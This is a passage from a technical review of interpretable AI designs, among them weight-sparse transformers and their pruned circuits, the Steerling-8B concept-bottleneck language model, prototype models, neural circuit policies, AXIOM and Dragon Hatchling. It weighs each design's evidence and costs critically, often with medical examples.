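The average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of open brackets, so it can lead the model to the wrong answer. Suppose the second head's threshold is 0.07. A nested list with two open brackets among 20 tokens has an average of 0.10, so the model correctly produces `]]`. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly produce `]`. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list raises the average, so the model should wrongly produce `]]`.

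Gao and colleagues tried both, and the model failed each time. The full, unpruned model failed on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. These successful predictions are stronger evidence than the circuit's small size, because they concerned inputs that had played no part in finding the circuit. Like the graph that showed asthma lowering the risk of death, the circuit also exposed a fault that nobody had thought to test for. Finding such faults matters in high-stakes use. The dense models' failure doesn't prove that they contain the same circuit, since other ways of counting could also break down on long lists.

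This circuit is less tidy than the one for strings. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers' description leaves out 59 other channels and neurons with 1,217 more edges. The researchers also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They think the circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. They could only partly explain how the model performs a third task, tracking a variable's type.

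### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in its specialised matrix units, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but say that even purpose-built chips could not close it, because sending each weight to the right place takes extra wiring. Guide Labs reports a smaller computing overhead for Steerling-8B, a language model that it built around named concepts.

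Size is also a problem. LLMs have billions of nonzero weights, but the OpenAI team struggled to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in 2026. The team thinks sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems, though it hopes to build some as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020. Nobody could use the current sparse models to write a discharge letter, and OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of their computation remain uninterpreted.

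Larger circuits might also be much harder to read. Commenting on a forum post by leogao (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The researchers accept that the circuits for complex behaviour would be enormous, and that some of this behaviour may have no simple description.

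### Bridges to an existing model

Even if sparse models take too much compute to use, they might still help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with a bridge before each attention and MLP component. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

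Training rewards accurate translation and also tests whether the two models compute in corresponding ways. It runs one model up to some point, translates its activations, and completes the computation with the other model. It then penalises any difference between the result and the dense model's original prediction. If the two models do matching work at each stage, switching between them should barely change the prediction.

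In one experiment, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They found the channel in the sparse model that records the type of mark, changed it to its value for a single mark, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second experiment, they tried, with less success, to make the dense model treat a line of code that should end in a line break as one that should end in a colon.

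The dense model in these experiments had only four layers, so the results are preliminary. For a large model, the team suggests training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important type of behaviour, such as deception. This would provide a post hoc explanation, but there would be more reason to think it is faithful than with most such explanations, because researchers could test it by sending changes across the bridge. But a hospital would still be relying on the dense model, and a narrow bridge would not reveal faults in that model's other behaviour.

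### Circuits that the full model does not use

Jacob Drori published a replication in February 2026, which the forum-post podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) also carried. Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and pruned them on three language tasks. On two of the tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, as OpenAI had found. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a narrower margin.

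Drori then tested the pruning software on a nonsense task. In the normal version, the model continues an opening such as "when Leo ran," with "he" and the same opening about Mia with "she". In the nonsense version, the correct continuations were "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The software found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with more than 95% accuracy, while the normal task needed about ten nodes.

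Nothing in the stories would lead a model to learn such a rule, so the pruning must have created the behaviour. The software can silence any combination of thousands of nodes. If two nodes normally cancel each other out, silencing one lets the other take effect. With enough nodes, the software can assemble a circuit that does something the full model never does.

Even when a model can perform a task, pruning can misrepresent how it does so. Drori used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori pruned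 it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the resulting circuits reached the target loss. Many of these were almost always wrong when the two people had the same gender, so an inspector who trusted one of them would wrongly expect the model to fail on those sentences.

The layers' rescaling step contributes to the problem. Pruning makes activations smaller, and this step then magnifies what is left, so a few nodes can have a much greater effect in the circuit than in the full model. Holding the scale fixed made the circuits much larger but didn't reliably make them behave more like the full model.

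These are all differences between a circuit and the model it came from, so they are evidence against the pruning method. They don't show that a sparse model is as tangled as a dense one, and Drori doesn't claim they do. But they weaken the main evidence that it is less tangled, because OpenAI's finding of circuits 16 times smaller depends on the same kind of pruning. Someone would have to repeat the comparison with a method that also requires circuits to behave like the full model on new inputs.

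The evidence is stronger for the circuits that OpenAI's researchers examined by hand, especially the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted the full model's mistakes. Drori also set silenced nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues had themselves warned that using averages, known as mean ablation, is an imperfect test. They found it much harder to satisfy a stricter test called causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with values it takes on other text.

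### Explaining one weight at a time

Sparse and dense models can also be compared without pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switch off a single weight and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. An LLM looks at the most affected places and writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short Python function.

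To test a rule $f$, they switch the weight off everywhere except where the rule applies, and calculate

$$\mathrm{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\mathrm{off}} - L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\mathrm{off}}$ is its loss with the weight off everywhere, and $L_f$ is its loss with the weight on only where the rule applies. If switching the weight off adds 0.004 to the loss, and restoring it where the rule applies cuts that increase to 0.001, the recovery is 75%. A second test restores the weight only where the rule does *not* apply. A rule counts as good if the recovery is at least 75% in the first test and at most 25% in the second, and if the rule applies to no more than half of the text. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the rule that the current word is "import" or "from" passed almost perfectly.

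They tested samples of nonzero weights from four models. The percentages with a successful rule were:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliable across ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, puts the proportion of explained weights at 17–35% for the sparse models and 5–9% for the dense ones. Those ranges match the column for new text. The strictest test lowers every figure but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. The proportion of explained weights is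 about six times as high in the sparse one as in the dense one.

This supports the claim that sparsity itself makes a model easier to read, whatever flaws the pruning has. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the zeros need no explanation, so most of a sparse model's parameters are accounted for. This is not very reassuring, because the model's output depends on the nonzero weights.

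A rule also describes when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Most of the rules only check the current token or its neighbours, and the method can't express an idea such as "this refers to a person", so some weights may have a simple role that it misses. The choice of LLM changed the percentages by up to about 30 points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

### Cheaper ways to make a model sparse

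Deleting connections from a finished model would take far less computation than training a sparse one, but it doesn't reliably make the model easier to understand. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) removed the 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons with the smallest weights. All 26 attention heads in a well-studied circuit for choosing between two names survived, but the heads that should have promoted the right name now suppressed it, and the model chose correctly only 17.7% of the time. It still scored better on the usual measure of text prediction than a version with attention heads removed at random. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning an image model made its circuits slightly larger when circuits were compared at equal fidelity to the model.

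Further training of an existing model works better. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports training GPT-2 to use only 0.22% of its attention edges, the links that carry information from one token's position to another's. The model's loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. Having so few edges makes it much easier to see where information travels, but no easier to see what the MLPs do with it.

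Korznikov and colleagues restrict activations instead of weights. When their model continues a story about hungry Jack, who "went looking for something to", 11 neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of the probability it gives to "eat". In 14 of 15 other examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons also reached 95%. Extrapolating from 35 small models, they estimate that an MLP needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss when the number of active neurons in each layer is cut from 64 to 8. That would make their method much more efficient than OpenAI's, but their main model has only five layers and writes children's stories, and the circuits include only MLP neurons.

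Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start with a trained dense model and approximate each weight matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices, so each unit between $A$ and $B$ connects to only a few input and output channels. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2 this way and fine-tuned the result. The fine-tuned model predicted text as well as a sparse model they had trained from scratch, and used less than 1% as much training data. But fine-tuning changes the model, so a circuit found in the replacement may not exist in the original.

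Their comparison raises another doubt about training sparse models from scratch. On two of four tasks, ablating the circuit they found in such a model barely hurt its performance or even improved it, so the circuit wasn't necessary. This is weak evidence against OpenAI's models, because about 32% of this model's weights were nonzero, compared with as few as 0.1% in OpenAI's. Yan and colleagues also tried their method on Qwen3.5-27B, a model with about 27 billion weights, but replaced only one of its matrices.

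## Language models built around named concepts or stored examples

A concept bottleneck is a layer that passes a model's predictions through variables with human-readable names. Researchers decide what these variables mean before training starts, whereas with a sparse model they have to work out what each part means afterwards. The company Guide Labs has built a concept bottleneck into a language model with eight billion weights.

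### Predicting through concepts

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottlenecks in 2020 for models that sort inputs into categories. As Madsen and colleagues describe the design, it splits a prediction into two steps:

$$x \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ } c \xrightarrow{\ \psi\ } y$$

A neural network $\phi$ turns the input $x$ into a list of concept values $c$, and a simple function $\psi$, such as a weighted sum, turns those values into the prediction $y$. For example, a network might assign a chest X-ray a value of 0.9 for "lung infiltrate" and 0.1 for "enlarged heart", and a short formula would turn these values into a probability of pneumonia. A doctor who can see that there is no infiltrate could set that value to zero and get a corrected prediction. However, someone must label the training data with concepts as well as outcomes.

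A fixed list of concepts cannot capture everything a model needs to write text, so later concept bottlenecks for generative models add unnamed variables to carry the remaining information.

### A library of 33,000 concepts

Steerling-8B applies this idea to general text. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents it as the first model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to its training data.

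To build a list of concepts, the developers first had an LLM read 44 million short passages and write about 500 million tags, such as "missing dog". Their software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters with similar meanings and discarded the incoherent ones. The LLM named the remaining clusters, and the developers merged near-duplicates. The final library has 33,732 concepts. About 38% concern science and 8% (roughly 2,700) concern medicine. A few describe tone or refer to demographic groups.

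A smaller network then labelled the training text, about 11 billion passages. Its labels are approximate. An LLM judge gave them an average of 2.94 out of 5 on passages held back from that network's training, on a scale where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 "moderately present". At earlier stages of the process, people rated small samples of the labels about 0.4 points higher than the judge did. Each label indicates only that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, and a missing label doesn't mean the concept is absent.

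### How a token's score becomes a sum

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in blanks, whereas most LLMs write from left to right. It starts with a block of 64 blanks, repeatedly fills the one it can predict most confidently, and moves on to the next block when the current one is full.

The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the step that scores each possible token. It splits the final list of numbers at each position, $h$, into three parts:

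$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $k_i$ is the strength of named concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is the direction the model has learned for it. The $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the corresponding strengths and directions for about 101,000 unnamed concepts, which the model forms without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position.

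To score a token $y$, the model multiplies $h$ by that token's weights $W_y$ and adds up the results. This step is linear, so the score splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i K_i^\top W_y + \sum_j u_j U_j^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y$$

Take an invented case in which the model must fill the blank in "because her kidneys are failing, the dose should be ___". Only three concepts are active, and the only candidates are "halved" and "doubled":

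| Term | Strength | Score for "halved" | Score for "doubled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 0.9 | +1.8 | −0.9 |
| Drug dosing | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Residual | n/a | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Total | | 3.3 | 0.8 |

Each concept's contribution is its strength multiplied by how well its direction matches the token's weights. For kidney disease and "halved", that is 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8. The gap of 2.5 between the totals gives "halved" a probability of about 92%. Setting the kidney concept to zero changes the totals to 1.5 and 1.7 and lowers the probability to 45%. The table therefore shows that the kidney concept made "halved" the more likely word, while the dosing concept gave neither word an advantage.

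The parts always add up exactly to the original score because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. This alone proves little, since anyone could choose arbitrary directions in an ordinary LLM, call the remainder a residual, and get an equally exact sum. Madsen and colleagues recognise that the result would be "practically vacuous" if the residual accounted for most of the score, so they delete some of the residual at random during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

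### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues set five conditions that a model must meet before they call it inherently interpretable. Three concern cause and effect. *Nativeness* requires the variables in an explanation to be part of the computation that produces the output. *Agreement* requires the explanation to predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it:

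$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \leq \xi$$

where $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ is the predicted change in the token's score, $\Delta\ell_y$ is the change that occurs, and $\xi$ is the error the developer will tolerate. In the invented case, the table predicts that removing the kidney concept will lower the score for "halved" by 1.8. If the other terms stay fixed, it does so exactly.

*Validity* requires these changes to be of a kind that appeared in training, because a model's response to a wholly unfamiliar input reveals little about its normal behaviour. Steerling-8B was trained on text with blanks, so blanking out a word of the prompt is a fair way to test whether that word mattered. The developers' method for tracing an output to the prompt is less clearly valid. It changes the numbers that represent each word in small steps, from those for a blank to those for the word, and averages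 the score's sensitivity along the way. The model was trained on blanks and words, but never on the values in between.

The remaining conditions concern meaning. *Interpretation* requires each label to describe accurately what its variable encodes. *Coverage* requires the explanation's variables to account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and the rest to be reported.

These conditions make "inherently interpretable" a more precise claim than it usually is, but a developer still chooses how much error to tolerate and how much coverage to require. The conditions also apply only to particular kinds of explanation. Madsen and colleagues write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

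The claim about training data is weaker still. According to the full paper, the method only finds training passages that resemble an output, although the release announcement describes tracing the output to the data that "drove" it. A separate network made the stored index of passages, so the developers trained a converter to translate Steerling-8B's activations into that network's format. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the retrieved passages influenced the model. A doctor could use the passages to find a possible source for a dose, but not to establish where the model learned it.

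### What the concept module costs

Guide Labs made all the measurements of Steerling-8B described here, and it has a commercial interest in the results. It has published the model's weights, so outside researchers can repeat the tests.

As its main result, the company reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The model averages 51.6% across seven benchmarks, while the six comparison models average 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. All six are small, and none is newer than early 2025, so the result provides little evidence about whether the model could match today's leading LLMs.

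It also describes the base model, before the developers trained it to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version, which is closer to what a hospital would use, averages 33.6% on six benchmarks, about 26% lower than the 45.4% average of five comparable models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question on subjects including medicine and law, Steerling-8B scores 44.6% and LLaMA3 8B scores 68.4%.

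The concept module may not have caused this gap. The developers found that they had used too little mathematics and code in the main stage of training and had blanked out too much of the text towards the end. Correcting these mistakes raised the base model's MMLU score by 17 points.

Training the same model with and without the module better isolates its effect on performance. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) compared such pairs at three sizes in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, an earlier post from the company, and found only a small gap in average accuracy for both left-to-right and diffusion models. Madsen and colleagues then trained many more models and fitted curves that relate loss to computation. They conclude that the module imposes a small offset that stays fixed as scale increases.

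The evidence that the concept module worsens performance only slightly is stronger than the evidence that this effect stays the same as computation increases. Adding the module made the fitted loss fall slightly faster with computation, but Madsen and colleagues attribute this partly to a handicap in their smallest models, where the module makes up much of the network. It accounts for about 89% of the weights in a model that had ten million before it was added, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. The paper describes the experiments as spanning three orders of magnitude of computation, but the amounts it lists differ by a factor of only about 50. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these experiments, and the comparison includes no model of its size without the module. The fitted curves predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72,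 but this can't show how well the same model would have done without the module.

Even so, the method seems to need much less compute to run than weight sparsity. It does take a lot of extra work beforehand to label over a trillion tokens of text.

### How much passes through named concepts

Guide Labs reported at release that more than 84% of the model's token-level scores came from the concept module. The later paper gives 87.6% for the finished base model and 89.3% after instruction tuning. For each token, it calculates

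$$\frac{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}|}{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}| + |\text{residual}|}$$

and then averages the result. In the invented case, the named concepts contribute 2.6 to "halved", the unnamed one 0.3 and the residual 0.4, so the share is 88%. It would still be 88% if the named concepts contributed 0.3 and the unnamed one 2.6. The published percentage therefore doesn't tell a doctor how much of a prediction passed through anything with a name.

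The developers train the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the labels leave unexplained. Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, these concepts are part of the model's own computation, but someone still has to work out what they mean after training. Up to 128 of the 160 concepts behind each token can be unnamed.

The residual can matter more than its average share suggests. The design that Ismail and colleagues described in December 2025 had no residual channel, so every prediction had to go through a named or unnamed concept. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because, in their small-scale tests, models trained without it performed noticeably worse. According to the release announcement, deleting it from the trained Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both results can be true, since the channel may help a model during training and matter less afterwards.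 But a benchmark average can hide close decisions where a tenth of the score is enough to change the answer.

### Do people recognise the concepts?

An LLM can give a fluent name to a meaningless group of words. To check for this, Madsen and colleagues tested the labels on people. For each concept $c$, they listed the words $w$ with the highest *lift*:

$$\mathrm{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

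If "dialysis" is one word in 1,000 in passages labelled with a kidney concept, but one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100.

In the first phase, nine people saw only these word lists, for 100 concepts sampled from different subject areas. They suggested a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly it formed a single concept. Of the 303 responses, 55% had a rating of 4 or 5, and 17% had a rating of 1 or 2, meaning that the words looked incoherent. Agreement was moderate, with the raters unanimous about whether the list was coherent on 53% of the concepts. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if raters never differed on the same concept, was 0.43.

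The second phase covered 34 concepts and eight raters, who didn't know where the names came from and never rated their own. They scored how well each name fitted the word list:

| Source of the name | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The concept library (written by an LLM) | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

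Raters gave the wrong names low scores, so they weren't approving just any plausible name. In direct comparisons, the library's name beat a human one with a probability of 0.62 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.66). This is good evidence that the LLM can name a group of words at least as well as these participants.

The study is much weaker evidence about Steerling-8B. The word lists came from labelled text, not from the model's activations, so the study tested the dictionary, not whether the model uses each entry in the sense given. The second phase also covered only about one concept in a thousand. Madsen and colleagues say that the study validates the labelling method, not each concept, and that some concepts need expertise the raters may have lacked. A hospital would have to check the medical concepts separately.

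The check that came closest to testing the model itself used an LLM judge, the same LLM that had written the concept labels. For each sampled concept, the judge compared the label with the tokens that the concept's direction favours most. The instruction-tuned model scored an average of 3.81 out of 5.

### The network before the concepts

Steerling-8B's final sum has the same form as the additive model for pneumonia, but its inputs are concept strengths computed by a transformer with billions of weights. The additive model's inputs are facts such as an age of 86, which a doctor can check against the patient. In the invented case, the table shows that kidney disease favoured "halved", but not why the concept's strength was 0.9 or whether the transformer had taken account of the patient's other drugs.

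This limits what an inspector could find. Suppose the transformer had learned the old pattern that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die. It could combine asthma with the rest of the record in its early layers and activate only a concept such as "low-risk patient" at the end. The explanation would include that concept but not asthma, whose effect a doctor would need to correct.

Ismail and colleagues offer a partial answer by tracing each concept back to the words that activated it. They use the same method that the developers use to trace outputs to the prompt, but with the concept's strength in place of the token's score. It might show that the word "asthma" had strengthened the concept "low-risk patient". But it measures how sensitive the concept is to each word and doesn't describe the steps in between, so the developer still has much the same problem as with an ordinary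 LLM.

The concepts are also mostly topics. A passage that rules out kidney disease is still about kidney disease, so the labelling system could reasonably give it the same label as a passage that diagnoses it. A doctor who sees "kidney disease" in an explanation therefore can't assume the model treated the patient as having it. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their library mainly describes what passages are about, and suggest that future libraries could be richer and change over time.

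### When a concept carries more than its name

A concept can also contain information that its label doesn't mention, which researchers call leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. An explanation using this variable would correctly predict what happens when someone changes it, but the variable's name would be incomplete.

Leakage could be dangerous in a decision about health or liberty. In the invented case, suppose two patients have equally severe kidney disease, but the concept's strength is 0.9 for a white patient and 0.8 for a Black patient. Each unit of strength adds 3.0 to the gap between "halved" and "doubled", so the difference of 0.1 reduces the gap by 0.3 for the Black patient and lowers the odds of "halved" by about 26%. Race has affected the dose, but the explanation lists only kidney disease. This concern is realistic because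 Han and colleagues measured an effect of race in two LLMs' kidney estimates.

Madsen and colleagues use several defences. Throughout the main training, they include a loss term that penalises concept strengths that disagree with the labels. They also sometimes replace the model's own strengths with the labels, so that the later step learns to use the labelled meaning. A further penalty discourages named and unnamed concepts from carrying the same information.

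None of these measures rules out leakage. A concept's strength can carry more information than its label, since 0.8 and 0.9 can both fit the label "present". The developers substituted labels at least half the time during the main stage of training, but phased this out in the next stage and didn't use it during instruction tuning. Without it, training to predict text could push extra information into the named concepts. The penalty on overlap detects only linear relationships and adjusts only the unnamed concepts. The measured overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 after instruction tuning.

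The paper's four main measures of interpretability don't test for leakage directly. They measure whether the model detects the labelled concepts, how much named and unnamed concepts overlap, how much of the score comes from outside the residual, and whether each concept makes suitable words more likely. A more direct test would change only the patient's race in thousands of invented cases and record how the strength of each concept changed. Anyone can already run such a test on an ordinary LLM's answers, but Steerling-8B would have the advantage of also showing which concepts contributed to a change in the answer.

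### Whether training for readability proves anything

A short forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to training the model on concept labels at all. It raises the concern that this could make a model look interpretable without the listed concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. On this view, once developers train a model to do well on a measure of readability, a good score no longer shows that people can read it.

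This objection goes too far as a claim about the final step, because a concept's contribution is part of the token's score and removing it changes the score by that amount. The objection is stronger as a claim about what the concepts mean. Training rewards the model for activating "kidney disease" on passages with that label, but matching those labels doesn't prove that the variable means the same thing in an unusual case. Three of the paper's four measures also closely follow what the developers trained the model to do, so improvement on them is unsurprising.

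The developers also tested steering the model by adding a concept's direction to its activations and checking whether the text changed to match. An LLM judge scored the results for 72 concepts from 0 to 2. Near the end of the main training stage, steering raised the concept's average presence score from 0.03 to 1.07. Describing the concept in the prompt instead gave a score of 0.91 and much better writing (1.59 for quality, against 0.97 with steering). About a third of the less common concepts never activated, however strongly the developers steered.

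They traced these failures to a breach of their own validity condition, because the model had never encountered such changes in training. After they trained the model to respond to these changes, its presence score rose to 1.25 and its quality score to 1.06. Steering therefore works to some extent, which confirms that the directions can affect what the model writes. But a concept that changes the text when amplified may still have little effect on the model's ordinary answers. To test that, researchers would have to remove the concepts an explanation lists for a real answer and check whether the answer changes more than when they remove other concepts of similar strength.

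### Shorter lists, prototypes and training examples

CB-LLM, a concept bottleneck for language models that Sun and colleagues presented in 2025, uses much smaller sets of concepts, which ChatGPT helped define for particular tasks. For sorting news articles, the concepts include world, sport, business and technology. Madsen and colleagues consider such lists far too narrow for training a general model. But a short list could be an advantage for a single high-stakes task, because a specialist could check every concept.

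*Prototype Transformer*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a language model that learns its concepts during training instead of having them fixed in advance. The model replaces attention with learned vectors called prototypes. Each prototype collects information from earlier text and passes it on, over shorter or longer distances. Some prototypes come to represent ideas that people can name, such as "woman", without any labels in training. The researchers report that the model performs well at generating text and on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

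This design puts readable parts inside the layers, where Steerling-8B has none. A researcher could in principle follow a concept through the text and edit it inside the layers. But nobody has specified what a prototype should mean, so people have to name it afterwards and check the name, as they do with autoencoder features.

PRISM, which Ley and colleagues introduced in 2026, ties predictions to training examples. According to Madsen and colleagues, it builds each prediction from a small number of prototypes, and each prototype corresponds to a group of similar passages in the training data. The prototypes' weights cannot be negative, so one prototype can't cancel another. A simple lookup finds the relevant passages about 500 times faster than methods that estimate how much each training example influenced the model.

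PRISM is also more closely linked to its stored examples than Steerling-8B, whose search for similar passages runs alongside the model and plays no part in the prediction. PRISM's prototypes help produce the output, so they explain it better by the test of nativeness. A network still has to determine which prototypes a new prompt resembles, as in the bird classifier that compares parts of pictures. Madsen and colleagues also note that PRISM works at a much smaller scale than Steerling-8B. If the approach can be extended to medical text, a doctor could see whether a suggested dose is based on passages from a prescribing guideline or from a web forum. The doctor would still have to check that the guideline is current and applies to the patient.

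## Other architectures, symbolic systems and hybrids

Concept and prototype models still pass their input through a large network before it reaches the readable parts. Other researchers have changed the network itself or replaced it with written rules. Comparing their claims requires asking what people can inspect, what the researchers measured, what they compared their systems with, and on what task.

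### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

A neural circuit policy is a small control network modelled on the nervous system of a threadworm. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) trained one to keep a car in its lane. It turns 32 numbers describing the road into a steering command using 19 neurons and 253 connections, few enough for an engineer to draw on one page.

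The 32 numbers come from a second network, which processes the camera image. The two networks together have 75,000 trainable parameters, according to *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), a press release from IST Austria, one of the institutes involved. Even if each of the 253 connections accounted for ten parameters, they would make up only about 3% of the total. An engineer could trace how the 32 numbers produced a left turn, but if the system mistook a shadow for the kerb, the mistake would probably be in the image network.

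The team compared the neural circuit policy with a convolutional network, a common design for images, and two recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment to the next. One of the recurrent networks, an LSTM, best predicted a human driver's steering on recorded video, but it drove badly when the team disturbed the camera images. The neural circuit policy handled the disturbed images much better, which supports the claim that it is robust.

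The claim about interpretability has less evidence behind it. In the press release, Ramin Hasani said that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". The paper illustrates this with maps of each neuron's activity during a drive, but a neuron that is active on left turns may not be helping to cause them. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) uses decision trees to describe when a neuron responds. One neuron in a neural circuit policy gave finer control when the car was to the right of the lane's centre. The researchers also removed neurons according to the trees' descriptions and recorded how the driving changed. Even a network of 19 neurons needed the trees as post hoc explanations.

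In *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu (2026) tested nine types of recurrent network, each with 19 neurons, on lane keeping. They measured how closely the neurons' activity followed the steering over one-kilometre simulated drives. The average correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.67 in summer scenery and from 0.32 to 0.77 in winter, with their own designs at or near the top. Correlation with steering is a weak measure of interpretability, because a neuron that copied the final steering command would score 1 without helping to explain why the car turned.

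### A game player built from objects

*AXIOM* (2025), a paper from the company VERSES, describes a system with no neural networks at all. It uses active inference, an approach in which an agent keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings and picks actions that should bring reward or useful information. AXIOM divides each frame of a video game into objects, each with a position, colour and shape. Leaving out random noise, it predicts an object's movement with

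$$x_t = D_l\, x_{t-1} + b_l$$

where $x_t$ is the list of the object's properties at time $t$, and $D_l$ and $b_l$ are the learned numbers for one type of motion, such as a ball in free flight. Another part of the system selects the type of motion from facts such as the object's position, the nearest other object and the player's action.

People can inspect these variables directly. In one game, a plot of where the system predicts it will lose points has a cluster at the bottom of the screen, where the player misses the ball. People can also find the part responsible for a problem and change it, as with the asthma curve in the pneumonia model. When the developers changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM treated the recoloured objects as new types and its performance dipped. Setting it to identify them by shape restored its performance.

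However, the developers measured reward and did not test whether people understood AXIOM. They compared it with two deep-learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten simple games they had designed, with 10,000 steps of play in each. AXIOM's average reward was higher than both systems' on six games, equal to the better system's on two, and lower than both on two. The developers nevertheless state in the paper that AXIOM did at least as well as the other systems in every game.

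The games also suit AXIOM because they consist of plain coloured shapes that mostly move smoothly, and its developers built assumptions about such objects into the system by hand. They acknowledge this as a limitation. To use the design for sepsis, someone would first have to decide what counts as an "object" in a patient's record.

### A language model with readable connections

Dragon Hatchling is closer to a replacement for an LLM, because it is a language model. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe how it stores what it has read so far in the strengths of connections between pairs of neurons. In simplified form, when activity in neuron $i$ precedes activity in neuron $j$, the connection between them strengthens:

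$$\sigma_{ij} \leftarrow \sigma_{ij} + y_i x_j$$

Here $\sigma_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection, and $y_i$ and $x_j$ are the activities of the two neurons. Activities are never negative, and in a typical model only about 5% of the $x$ values are above zero at once.

A researcher can therefore look up which connections strengthened as the model read a sentence. Kosowski and colleagues, who work for the company Pathway, searched for connections that distinguish sentences about a given concept from other sentences. They found one that strengthened when the text mentioned a currency, in English ("British Pound") or French ("livre sterling"). They then tested it on 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics, all written by ChatGPT. The connection's strength separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.95.

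Because the sentences were new, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But a Dragon Hatchling model with only 25 million parameters can have 32,768 neurons, which make about a billion pairs, so a few clear examples are weak evidence about the rest. The test also can't show whether the model uses the currency connection, which would require an ablation. Nor can it show whether an ordinary transformer would do any worse, and probes can find signals for concepts in transformers too.

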